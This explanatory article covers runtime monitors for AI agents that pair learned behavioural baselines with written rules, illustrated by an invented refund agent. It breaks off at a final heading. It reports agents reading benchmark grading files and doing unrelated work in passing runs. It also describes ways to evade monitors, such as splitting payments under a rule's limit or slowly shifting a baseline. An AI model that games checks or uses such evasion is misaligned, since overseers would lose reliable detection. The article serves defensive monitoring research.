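# Runtime monitors for AI agents that combine learned behaviour with written rules

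## What a runtime monitor does and why it may have two parts

A runtime monitor for an AI agent is separate software that reads the record of the agent's actions while the agent is working, and raises an alarm or intervenes when something looks wrong. Some monitors have two parts. The learned part compares the current run with a statistical model of the agent's past behaviour, and the rule part checks the run against conditions that people wrote in advance. Computer-security researchers built two-part monitors in the 1980s to watch human users, and much of the reasoning behind the design, including doubts about it, dates from then.

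### Agents, traces and the moment of checking

An agent here is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool call is a short structured request, such as "send this mail" or "run this database query", which the model writes and ordinary software executes. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, that such actions can be irreversible. Their examples are an unauthorised payment and a misconfigured software deployment. By contrast, a reader can disregard a chatbot's bad answer.

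In an invented example, a shop runs an agent that handles refund requests, with tools to look up an order, ask a manager for approval, pay a refund and write to the customer. The shop has one written rule, that a manager must approve any refund above $200 before the agent pays it. The agent's trace is the ordered record of a single run. When a customer asks for $340 back, the trace might contain the customer's message, the order lookup and its result, the approval request and the manager's approval, the payment call with its amount and account number, and the closing email. If the agent had paid before asking for approval, the trace would contain the same entries in a different order, and the run would have broken the rule.

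*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents in a trace, along with tool calls and their results. The reason it gives for using traces also applies to those that contain only tool calls and results: a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. For example, a customer with a valid claim to $340 would receive it whether or not a manager saw the request.

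The shop can check a trace at three different moments. An audit examines the whole trace after the run, without time pressure, but by then the money is gone. An alarm during the run comes sooner but has to rely on an incomplete trace. Blocking happens after the model requests an action and before the action is executed, so the agent has to wait for the verdict, and a mistaken verdict can stop a legitimate refund. *A closer look at Intrusion Detection System for web applications* (Agarwal and Hussain, 2018) distinguishes intrusion detection systems, which report to an administrator, from intrusion prevention systems, which can also block. A runtime monitor may raise alarms or block, but auditing is a separate job, even when the same software does it.

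Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce agent safety, and cite a study of household agents in which it cut unsafe actions by about 65%. But the guarantees they found cover only single steps or short stretches of a run, and a blocked agent may find another unsafe route. They also assign the lowest certainty grade to seven of the nine main claims in their review, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

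### Unusual, forbidden and harmful

A shop might want both parts in the monitor for its refund agent, because being unusual, being forbidden and being harmful are separate properties of the agent's actions.

Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle, and the agent pays 300 refunds in a day instead of the usual dozen or so. A manager has approved every refund that needed approval. Any baseline (the learned model of what the agent normally does) that counts refunds will rate this day as very unlikely. An anomaly is only an improbable event, so the day counts as one even though the agent has broken no rule and done no harm.

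Suppose the managers have slipped into approving large refunds at the end of the shift, after the agent has paid them, and the recorded runs used to build the baseline are full of these late approvals. The baseline then contains pay-then-approve as the normal order, so these runs raise no alarm, and a run in the correct order may even beLabelled unusual. The habit doesn't affect the rule part. The shop's rule is a temporal rule, which is a rule about the order or timing of several events. The rule part therefore searches the trace for an approval before the payment and raises an alarm every time it finds none, however common late approvals have become.

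In another week the agent pays a hundred refunds of $199 to one account. Each refund is under the limit, so the shop's only rule does not apply, and the shop loses $19,900. A baseline can expose this if it tracks the right quantity. If each refund is a separate run, each trace looks like an ordinary small refund, and only a count across runs reveals the pattern.

A single $150 refund on a forged receipt is even harder for the monitor to catch. The refund is harmful, but it matches usual behaviour and the written rules allow it, so neither part has a basis for flagging it. The combined monitor therefore still has gaps, and only tests on real traces can show whether it outperforms the better part alone.

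### Three senses of "learned"

In this field, "learned" refers to three quite different mechanisms, and readers can easily attribute one mechanism's results to another.

A baseline is fitted to recordings of the agent at work, ideally with nothing bad in them, and measures how far a new run departs from those recordings. Fitting it requires no examples of attacks. A trained classifier needs recorded runs labelled as attacks or non-attacks, and it learns to separate the two groups. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the trace and an instruction, such as to decide whether the payments look fraudulent. It relies on its general training and is not fitted to this agent's past runs.

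Only the baseline learns what is normal for this agent. An LLM judge may well rate a hundred identical payments to one account as suspicious, since that would be odd in almost any shop. But it can't take into account that this shop pays a dozen refunds a day unless somebody writes that into its instruction. A classifier may flag the same payments if its training data included similar attacks.

Agarwal and Hussain make an older version of this distinction, between misuse detection, which works from knowledge of malicious behaviour, and anomaly detection, which works from knowledge of normal behaviour. On that division, an attack classifier belongs with signatures (written patterns of known attacks), even though it is learned. It may well share their main weakness, which is missing attacks unlike the known ones. The baseline's weakness is harmless but strange behaviour that did not occur during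 the training period, as in the kettle recall. Good results for a "learned monitor" therefore bear directly on the two-part design only if the monitor contains a baseline.

### Where the two-part design comes from

According to SRI International's *History* of its own projects, Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann developed a model for real-time intrusion detection at the California research institute in 1984 and 1985. Denning published the model in 1987. SRI used it to build a prototype, the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES), based on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally, so unusual patterns of use reveal intruders.

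Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988), in *IDES*, describe how the prototype turned that hypothesis into arithmetic. IDES kept profiles of users, of remote computers and of the monitored machine as a whole, with 36 measures among them, connect time being one. It updated the profiles at the end of each day and gave older data less weight. To score a user's session it computed

$$t^2 = (X-\mu)^{\top} C^{-1} (X-\mu)$$

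where $X$ is the list of the session's measurements, $\mu$ is the list of that user's historical averages, and $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measure varies and which ones tend to vary together. A large departure in a measure that always fluctuates adds little to $t^2$, while the same departure in a steady measure adds a lot. IDES signalled an anomaly when $t^2$ fell outside the range that should contain 95% of its values. Even with a perfectly fitting model, then, about one ordinary session in twenty would have raised an alarm.

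IDES judged sessions before they ended. If it had compared running totals with historical averages, a user who normally stayed connected for three hours would have looked anomalous for most of that time. IDES therefore used the historical average for any measure still below it and the observed value for any measure above it. As a result, too much activity could raise an alarm immediately, but too little could raise one only after the user had logged out. Any monitor that reads an agent's trace as it grows faces the same difficulty of judging an unfinished session.

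Lunt and colleagues also explain why profiles alone are not enough. Some users work erratic hours from several places, so almost anything counts as normal for them and an impostor goes unnoticed. A legitimate user whose abuse is habitual never departs from his profile, which is the same problem as with the refund agent that pays first and approves afterwards. An insider who knows that his behaviour is being compared with a profile can change it slowly until an attack counts as normal. Lunt and colleagues therefore added fixed rules that do not depend on anyone's past behaviour. For example, one rule treats more than three consecutive failed logins for one user within five minutes as an attempted break-in.

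They were equally frank about the weaknesses of rules used alone. Such rules describe known attacks, but the greatest threat may be attacks nobody has tried yet, and the people who write the rules are always catching up. They wrote that combining rules with learned behaviour "has the strengths of both approaches". In 1988 this was a design argument, because much of the rule base was still only planned and no test of the combination supported the claim.

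SRI rebuilt IDES as NIDES between 1992 and 1994. *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995) describes its three relevant components. A statistical component kept a profile of each user. A rule base held patterns of known intrusions and of violations of a site's security policy. A resolver used the results of both to decide whether to alert the security officer.

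SRI International calls the resolver a "results-fusion component", but Anderson and colleagues describe simpler filtering. One user action could generate tens or hundreds of audit records, which could set off a burst of alarms from the statistical component. The resolver removed the duplicates. The officer could also switch off alerts for a user who was about to do something unusual, as the shop might during the kettle recall, and the system still logged the suppressed alerts. A separate batch mode let the officer test a new set of rules on archived records before using it live.

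According to the NIDES summary, an intruder who reads the rule base can devise a strategy to evade it, so the rules themselves need protection. The same applies to agents. The hundred refunds of $199 are what a fraudster would arrange after reading the shop's rule.

Most of these early rules described attacks, but in the same years Calvin Ko, at the University of California, Davis, wrote rules that described intended behaviour. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) covers programs that run with more powers than the user who starts them. Their flaws are often subtle and very hard to find, so a monitor that needs to know a flaw in advance will miss many attacks. Ko's approach is to write down what each program should do, given its function and the system's security policy, and to report any other behaviour. The prototype detected several known attacks at once,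 but this was a modest test because the method's main attraction is detecting unknown ones.

The refund rule is a specification in Ko's sense, since it describes a correct large refund and doesn't describe fraud. Agarwal and Hussain call the use of rules about allowed and disallowed events policy-based detection. They say its drawbacks are that a specialist has to write the policies and that two policies can conflict when one event triggers both. In a hybrid system, the components can also disagree, with one classing an event as safe and the other classing it as an intrusion. The designer has to decide in advance which verdict counts and whether the components run side by side or in sequence.

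### Measuring a monitor

In a project named Safeguard, SRI applied the statistical component of NIDES to application programs instead of people, to test whether it could detect one program masquerading as another. Some of the simulated masquerades were programs that used unusually large amounts of resources, and others were standard programs that SRI scored against the profile of a different program. Anderson and colleagues report 101 detections in 130 opportunities and a false-positive rate of 1.3%. These early figures cover only the learned part of the monitor, because the test did not use the rule base.

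Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of bad runs that raise an alarm. In Safeguard, it was 101 out of 130, or 78%. The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that raise an alarm. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score at or above which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also raises more false alarms.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but less useful to the shop, which has to pick one threshold. A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a false-positive rate the staff can handle.

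Staff experience a monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision also depends on the attack rate, the share of all runs that are attacked or otherwise bad. If half of all runs are bad, a detector with Safeguard's recall and false-positive rate will be correct in about 98% of its alarms. With the same detector and threshold, only about 38% of alarms will be correct if one run in a hundred is bad.

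## How a monitor learns an agent's normal behaviour

To build a baseline, a developer records an agent's runs, turns each one into features (numbers or symbols that a statistical model can use), fits such a model to the runs that seem good, and chooses a threshold for judging new runs. The arithmetic can be very simple, but deciding which runs count as normal is harder, especially when the agent's model, tools or work change.

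### What to record

An agent is easiest to record at the gateway its tool calls pass through. *TraceAegis* (2025), an anomaly detector for agents, collects each tool's input and output there, along with the order of the calls. It uses only these records because operators often cannot obtain the agent's detailed prompts or internal reasoning. The records cover nearly everything the refund agent does, since looking up an order and paying a refund are each a single call to the shop's own systems.

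An agent's log can omit what the programs it runs do. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts a helper script, which then reads the user's private login keys and uploads them. The agent's log contains one command, but not the files read or where they were sent. AgentSpy therefore runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system) of every process the agent starts. Monitoring did not significantly change how long the agents took.

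A monitor can also read the model's activations, the internal numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) got their best results this way in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent their model from a provider usually lack.

### Turning a trace into features

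Counts are the simplest features. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of general security monitoring, includes a detector that describes each hour of activity by the number of events, distinct actions, refusals and destinations, the bytes moved, and the share of events outside 07:00 to 20:00. Such counts would reveal the hundred $199 refunds if they included refunds per recipient. But they don't record order, so a payment made before approval looks the same as one made after it.

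Another detector in the study uses the order of events rather than their counts. It turns each event into a symbol for its source, action and outcome. Once it has recorded a pair of consecutive events 20 times, it raises an alarm if the next event is not among the ten most likely to follow that pair. The symbols don't include time, so a hundred refunds in an hour would get the same score as a hundred in a month.

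Neither kind of feature captures what the agent wrote in a tool call. Developers capture this with text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to text so that similar texts get similar lists. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the text matters on RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions that include tool calls. On tasks absent from its training data, a detector reached an AUROC of 0.640 with tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments, and 0.917 with embeddings of the arguments and responses. The attacks mostly substitute an argument or falsify a response without changing the sequence of tools. Even with embeddings, recall was only 0.368 on the 57 test sessions in which the attacker had altered only the inputs.

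Zavrak's detectors are classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so these results show where there is evidence of an attack, but a baseline of normal behaviour may not detect it as easily. Text also varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. Naagarajan and Streif used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and scored each run by how much its text differed from that of successful runs. When they changed the language model that played the customer, the AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547. To reduce this variation, *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour without examples of it, summarises each action without its task-specific details before embedding it.

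### From features to an alarm

Suppose the shop has recorded 1,000 order look-ups. A reply to the customer came next 700 times, a refund 290 times and a data export 10 times. The baseline can simply be these proportions, and the anomaly score of a step can be its surprise in bits, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the step's probability:

| Step after the look-up | Times recorded | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
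|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 700 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Refund | 290 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| Data export | 10 | 0.01 | 6.6 |

Each extra bit of surprise means the step is half as likely. If the agent deletes a customer's account after a look-up, which has never happened before, the formula gives infinite surprise. A common fix is to add one imaginary observation of every possible step. With four possible steps, the deletion then has a probability of 1/1,004 and a surprise of about 10 bits.

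The shop also has to combine the step scores into a score for the run, and the obvious methods all have drawbacks. Adding the scores penalises long runs, because twenty ordinary steps of 0.5 bits each total 10 bits, more than a three-step run that includes an export. Averaging hides single bad steps, because one export among nineteen ordinary steps raises the average only from 0.5 to 0.8 bits. Taking the highest score avoids this problem but misses runs in which many steps are slightly odd.

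Naagarajan and Streif use the highest score. They compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the model's $d$ activations over successful runs, and score step $t$ by

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations just before the agent acts. This resembles the IDES formula, except that it ignores how the measures vary together. When they compared ways of combining the steps on 13 datasets, the maximum was best or tied for best on only three. They had chosen it in advance and kept it, which makes their results more credible than if they had picked the winner afterwards.

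Designers can set the threshold using only the good runs. Naagarajan and Streif set it so that 10% of good runs exceed it. The count-based detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses the 99.5th percentile of hourly scores, which gives one false alarm about every eight days per monitored agent if future behaviour resembles past behaviour. In the refund example, a threshold of 6 bits would flag every export, including the ten in the record, which may all have been legitimate.

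Naagarajan and Streif tested a similar simple baseline, a map of which tool follows which in successful runs. They scored each run mainly by the share of its transitions missing from the map. On 660 τ-bench runs, this gave an AUROC of 0.619, compared with 0.716 for counting a run's steps and 0.787 for the activation score. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which builds state diagrams from recorded runs, reports 0.653 to 0.747 for an unsupervised score on two sets of software-engineering runs. These results are weak, but they don't establish how well baselines detect attacks. In most of the τ-bench failures, the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human, which can look like normal behaviour.

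### Trajectory Guard

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried a standard method, which embeds each step of a run, averages the embeddings, and passes the result to an off-the-shelf outlier detector. The best of three detectors reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.69. Advani blames the averaging for diluting the bad steps. That is plausible, but the other two detectors scored 0.55 and 0.53, below the score of about 0.63 that flagging every run in the test set would have achieved, so poor tuning may also have contributed.

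Trajectory Guard replaces the average with a recurrent autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, and a recurrent one reads its input in order. This one compresses the embedded steps of a run into 128 numbers and reconstructs the sequence from them. Because it was trained only on good runs, it should rebuild familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly. A separate branch turns the task description into another 128 numbers, so the monitor can compare the run with the task.

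Training has two aims, and the quantity it minimises is their weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The reconstruction term is the squared error between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. It teaches the network which steps tend to occur together and in what order. The contrastive term teaches it which runs suit which tasks. For a task $v_T$, its own run $v_s$ and another task's run $v_{s'}$, the term is

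$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(v_T,v_s)-d(v_T,v_{s'})+1\bigr)$$

where $d$ is distance. The penalty disappears once the right run is closer to the task than the wrong run by at least 1. Training proceeds in batches of 16, so each task comes with 15 wrong runs, all of them good runs for some other task.

The refund agent shows why both training terms might matter. If a customer asks to correct an address and the agent looks up the order, gets approval and pays a refund, the steps are in the right order but don't fit the request. The contrastive term targets this mistake, and the reconstruction term targets steps that don't belong together. On a validation set, the contrastive term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction term alone 0.75 and the two together 0.92. A shop whose agent handles only refunds might gain less from the contrastive term, because the runs used as wrong examples in each batch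 would be nearly identical to the right one.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good runs from two public collections, one with plain-language steps for businesses such as banks and telecoms companies, and the other with structured tool calls. Advani made anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one telecoms task about roaming charges and a phone upgrade, GPT-5 added a search for new applications to download. The network never trained on these altered runs, but Advani used some of them to choose the threshold. The final test used 1,000 good runs, 836 altered ones, 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval and 184 failures from Who&When, a set of logs from multi-agent systems.

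| Detector | F1, altered runs | Recall, RAS-Eval | Recall, Who&When | Milliseconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 |

The F1 score covers two rather different results. The false-positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, is roughly 4% on the structured tool calls and 9% on the plain-language steps. The recall on RAS-Eval and Who&When is harder to interpret because those test sets contained no good runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have had perfect recall on both. These results can't show whether Trajectory Guard separates good runs from bad ones in unfamiliar settings or just flags runs because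 the setting is unfamiliar.

Its speed is a clearer advantage. It takes 161 milliseconds even on an ordinary processor, so a check before every payment would be practical. Most of the judges it beat ran on remote servers, though, so their times probably include network delay. It does worse on long runs, with F1 falling from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. Advani attributes the drop to representing every run, whatever its length, with 128 numbers.

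### Learning from labelled errors

Trajectory Guard's network learns only from good runs. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier on both good and bad runs, so it learns what errors look like as well as what is normal. The verifier also identifies the first faulty step, so the agent can return to the step before it and try again.

Liu and colleagues get labels with little effort by inserting an error at a chosen step of a good run and having a language model continue from there. They therefore know that the new run is bad and where it went wrong. The errors include faulty reasoning, wrong tool calls, pointless loops and carrying on after the task is finished or has become impossible. The dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them good. Human reviewers of 500 runs agreed with the error type in 96.2% of cases and with the location in 94.5%.

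The verifier is Qwen3-4B, a small language model given extra training on this set. The training raised its F1 (averaged over good and bad runs) from 70.4% to 81.8%, and its score for locating the error from 5.5% to 53.8%. A correct location requires the right step number and a roughly matching description of the error. Liu and colleagues added the description because models could reach about 71.5% on location by guessing the step without identifying the fault. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar shortcut on some τ-bench splits, where always picking the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

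In another test, Liu and colleagues left one domain, tasks in simulated physical environments, out of the training. The F1 for detection barely fell, from 83.8% with full training to 83.1%, but the location score dropped from 52.5% to 38.3%. General signs of error may therefore transfer better than the details of where errors occur. However, all the errors were generated by the same method, and none involved fraud. A verifier trained this way could easily miss the hundred $199 refunds. Going back a step also has limited value for the shop, which can't take back money it has already sent.

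### One agent with many jobs

Suppose all ten exports in the shop's record came from a month-end accounting job, which looks up ten orders and exports each one. The single baseline gives every export 6.6 bits, which causes false alarms during the accounting job and may be too low for an export during a refund. If each job has its own baseline, with the same imaginary observations as before, an export scores about 0.3 bits in the accounting job and 10 bits in a refund.

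Bühler and colleagues found some evidence that tasks have distinct patterns. They ran agents three times on each of 77 tasks and summarised every run by the commands, files and hosts it used. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more alike than sets that included a run of another task. Naagarajan and Streif show how treating different tasks alike can cause errors. Failing airline runs were longer than successful ones, while failing retail runs were slightly shorter, so a length threshold that helps in one domain misleads in the other. They recommend calibrating for each deployment, although on their larger dataset the activation score did about as well across the two domains as within them.

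MI9, a governance framework for agents, keeps a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each goal. Splitting past runs by goal leaves fewer runs for each baseline, and the monitor has to identify the agent's current goal. If it infers the goal from the customer's message, a fraudster can make a data export look normal by asking for accounting help.

### A new agent without history

Naagarajan and Streif tested how few successful runs a baseline needs. The AUROC of their activation score fell only slightly with fewer runs, from 0.842 with 21 to at least 0.81 with five and 0.803 with three. The 0.842 figure is slightly too high because some of the scored runs were also in the reference, and the fair value is 0.781.

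This is less encouraging for a new agent than it sounds, because the shop also needs a threshold. If it has five good runs and sets the threshold at their highest score, the next good run has a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 runs. A short record is also likely to miss rare but legitimate steps. If exports follow 1% of look-ups, there is about a 60% chance that none of the first 50 look-ups is followed by an export.

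The shop could instead borrow runs from similar agents. *ProvAgent* (2026), which detects threats in computer systems, compares a suspicious item with the most similar item on record and with harmless peers of the same type. It treats the item as an anomaly only if the behaviour that differs also looks abnormal in itself. For AI agents, the choice of peers may depend on the underlying model. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the working habits of 18 models, such as whether they ask questions or state their assumptions, on 86 everyday tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.93 with one another and Qwen models 0.91, but Claude models averaged 0.77, below the 0.80 average for all pairs. Pooling runs by model family would therefore suit some families and not others.

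Trajectory Guard is also, in effect, a pooled baseline, because it learns from many businesses at once. It does not report a false-positive rate on its outside test sets. A new business would want that figure most, particularly because monitors have failed measurably on tools absent from their training data.

### New models and new tools

An agent's habits also change when the shop replaces the model behind it. In Song and colleagues' comparison, GPT and Gemma models often finished tasks without running code, while Claude and Qwen models often ran code both before and after their first substantial answer. A Claude agent would probably look unusual from the start against a baseline of tool sequences from a GPT agent. A new tool has a similar effect because the record at first contains no calls to it.

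The shop may not know that the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update hosted models without changing the address customers use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

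The strictest remedy, from *Recursive Governance* (2026), is to suspend the agent when the provider releases a new version, discard the baseline, build another and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation. This protects against a stale baseline, but it takes the agent out of service and depends on the provider announcing the release. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) suggests a narrower criterion, under which a new date or dataset matters only if the distribution of normal behaviour has materially changed. The shop could apply it by replaying a fixed set of requests every week and rebuilding the baseline when the scores shift.

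Naagarajan and Streif ran a small test of rebuilding the baseline. When they made the agent's choices more random, the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old baseline, then recovered to 0.814 with a new one. A new model is a much larger change. An update can also make the old threshold useless without changing how runs are ranked. If the update adds 2 bits to every run's score, the AUROC stays the same, but far more good runs may exceed the old threshold.

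### Bad habits in the record

Suppose managers approved 400 of the shop's 1,000 recorded large refunds only after the agent had paid them. Payment before approval then has a surprise of 1.3 bits, less than an ordinary refund after a look-up. Frequent updating can make unwanted behaviour even less surprising, as the designers of IDES already feared. If exports gradually rise from 1% to 25% of the steps after a look-up and the baseline is updated to match, their surprise falls from 6.6 bits to 2. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) makes the same criticism of statistical baselines in network security, which may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists.

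Naagarajan and Streif tested a related problem by adding failed runs to the supposedly good set. When these made up 30% of the set, the text score's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activation score's stayed around 0.84. They explain that most steps in a failed run are normal, so the activation score's average over steps barely changes, but the text score averages over runs and so includes each failed run's text directly. The test doesn't cover a habit like late approval, which would appear in a large share of the shop's successful runs.

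Keeping only successful runs would not remove such habits. Bühler and colleagues looked at tasks on which all three of an agent's runs passed the benchmark's tests. In 18% of these cases the agent did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. A baseline built from passing runs would have included both as normal behaviour.

To control updates, the shop needs a standard for admitting runs that doesn't come from the runs themselves. It can hold back new runs until someone reviews a sample, and keep an old baseline alongside the new one so that slow changes stay visible. It can also apply its written rules to the record before fitting the monitor, and the approval rule would pick out all 400 late approvals.

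## How a monitor enforces written rules

To apply the approval rule while the agent works, the shop has to specify when the monitor checks, which conditions it tests and how it responds.

### Rules on a single call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such rules. An AgentSpec rule has three working parts. The trigger is an event, such as the agent requesting a certain tool, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The check is a list of conditions that must all hold. The enforcement is the response. AgentSpec intercepts the model's request before the tool runs. In this form, the shop's rule would look roughly like this:

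```
rule @large_refund
trigger pay_refund
check
    amount_above_200
    !manager_approved
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the agent tries to pay the $340 refund before a manager has approved it, both conditions hold and AgentSpec blocks the payment. Once a manager approves it, the second condition no longer holds and the payment goes through.

The shop could replace `stop` with one of three other responses. AgentSpec can ask the user to confirm, but the user in a refund conversation is the customer, so the shop would have to redirect the question to a manager. AgentSpec can instead run a different action, such as sending the approval request, or have a language model re-examine the situation, although the outcome then depends on a model's judgement again.

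The two conditions are names for ordinary code that the shop has to supply. The code for `amount_above_200` reads one number from the pending call. The code for `manager_approved` has to search the earlier trace or a database, and AgentSpec's basic grammar has no operators for sequence or time. Someone reading the rule therefore can't tell whether an approval for a different order would count.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. It stopped over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, on prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. It eliminated every hazardous action in ten categories of simulated household tasks, and it kept self-driving software within the law in every scenario tested. The checks took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught only 71% of the household hazards. These results show that the mechanism works on hazards someone has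 anticipated. But the success rates count only unsafe actions, so a rule that blocked everything would also score 100%.

### Rules about the order of events

An agent can also break a policy through a series of calls that are each acceptable on their own. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video. The policy required the agent to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it to pick out moving objects, but the agent skipped the validation. Every call was valid and the final output passed its format check, so a monitor that checked one call at a time would have missed the violation.

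Their monitor, VIGIL, uses temporal rules. The shop's rule can be written as

$$\Box\bigl(\text{refund}(x)\wedge \text{amount}(x)>200 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond^{-}\,\text{approved}(x)\bigr)$$

where $\Box$ means "at every step", $\Diamond^{-}$ means "at some earlier step" and $x$ is an order. Because the same $x$ appears on both sides, an approval for one order doesn't permit a refund on another.

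Before each call runs, VIGIL converts the trace so far into events with named arguments and fills in the rule with the orders and amounts it finds there. It then passes everything to an SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories), a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Suppose the agent has looked up order 1041 and emailed the customer, and now requests a $340 refund. In simplified form, the solver receives these statements:

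1. Event 1 is a look-up of order 1041.
2. Event 2 is an email to the customer.
3. Event 3 is a refund of $340 on order 1041.
4. If event 3 is a refund above $200 on order 1041, then event 1 or event 2 is an approval of order 1041.

The last statement is the shop's rule applied to this trace. Since the trace is finite, "at some earlier step" becomes a short list of possibilities, which a solver can handle directly. Each event has only one type, so the four statements contradict each other and VIGIL blocks the refund. The solver also returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that together contradict each other. The core omits irrelevant facts, such as the wording of the email, and identifies event 3 as the offending call.

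On 152 labelled runs from two benchmarks, VIGIL had a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. Its F1 score was 15.8 points above that of the strongest competing defence. Li and colleagues also ran it on 216 executions of published "skills" (packages of instructions and tools for agents). It found 34 confirmed violations, including one caused by a defect in NVIDIA's specifications that the maintainer acknowledged.

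About one in ten of VIGIL's alarms on the labelled runs was wrong, even though a solver applies rules exactly. The errors presumably arise earlier, when VIGIL translates written specifications into logic and raw tool calls into events. VIGIL also relies on a complete record of the agent's actions, so it can miss what a script does. AgentSpy is meant to close that gap.

### Faults of the agent and faults of its environment

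Suppose the shop's approval service breaks down and returns a blank record, and the agent then pays the $340 refund. If the alarm reports only an unapproved refund, an engineer might rewrite the agent's instructions instead of repairing the service.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor named ContrAgent, which expresses each requirement as a contract. A contract pairs an assumption about what the environment must supply with a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. For example, a shop might assume that every reply from its approval service names an order and a manager, and require that the agent never pay a large refund without approval. The environment's behaviour includes tool results, user messages and permissions, and the agent's behaviour consists of the calls it makes.

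ContrAgent translates each half into a finite automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the trace. For a single order, the refund guarantee needs only three states: not approved, approved and violated. An approval moves the machine from "not approved" to "approved", and a large refund without one moves it to "violated", where it stays. Because the monitor keeps only the current state, a check takes no longer at the end of a long run than at the start.

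ContrAgent attributes the fault to the environment if the assumption has been permanently violated, and to the agent if only the guarantee has. In the first case, it can withhold the faulty reply from the agent, but this doesn't undo whatever the tool has already done. In the second, it can reject the agent's call, and it then tells the agent which contract was involved and, where possible, what to do first.

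Before using a set of contracts, ContrAgent also checks whether they can all be satisfied at once and lists the smallest groups that can't. This partly answers Agarwal and Hussain's objection that written policies can conflict, since the shop can find logical conflicts before a customer runs into them.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. They used 40 tasks per domain, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model.

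| Set-up | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| LLM judge checking each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% with the procedure in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

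The contracts came from the same procedures that define the benchmark's correct answers, which makes this a favourable setting for rules. They still detected only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential reading of the trace raised detection by 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts cover.

### What a monitor cannot enforce by stopping a run

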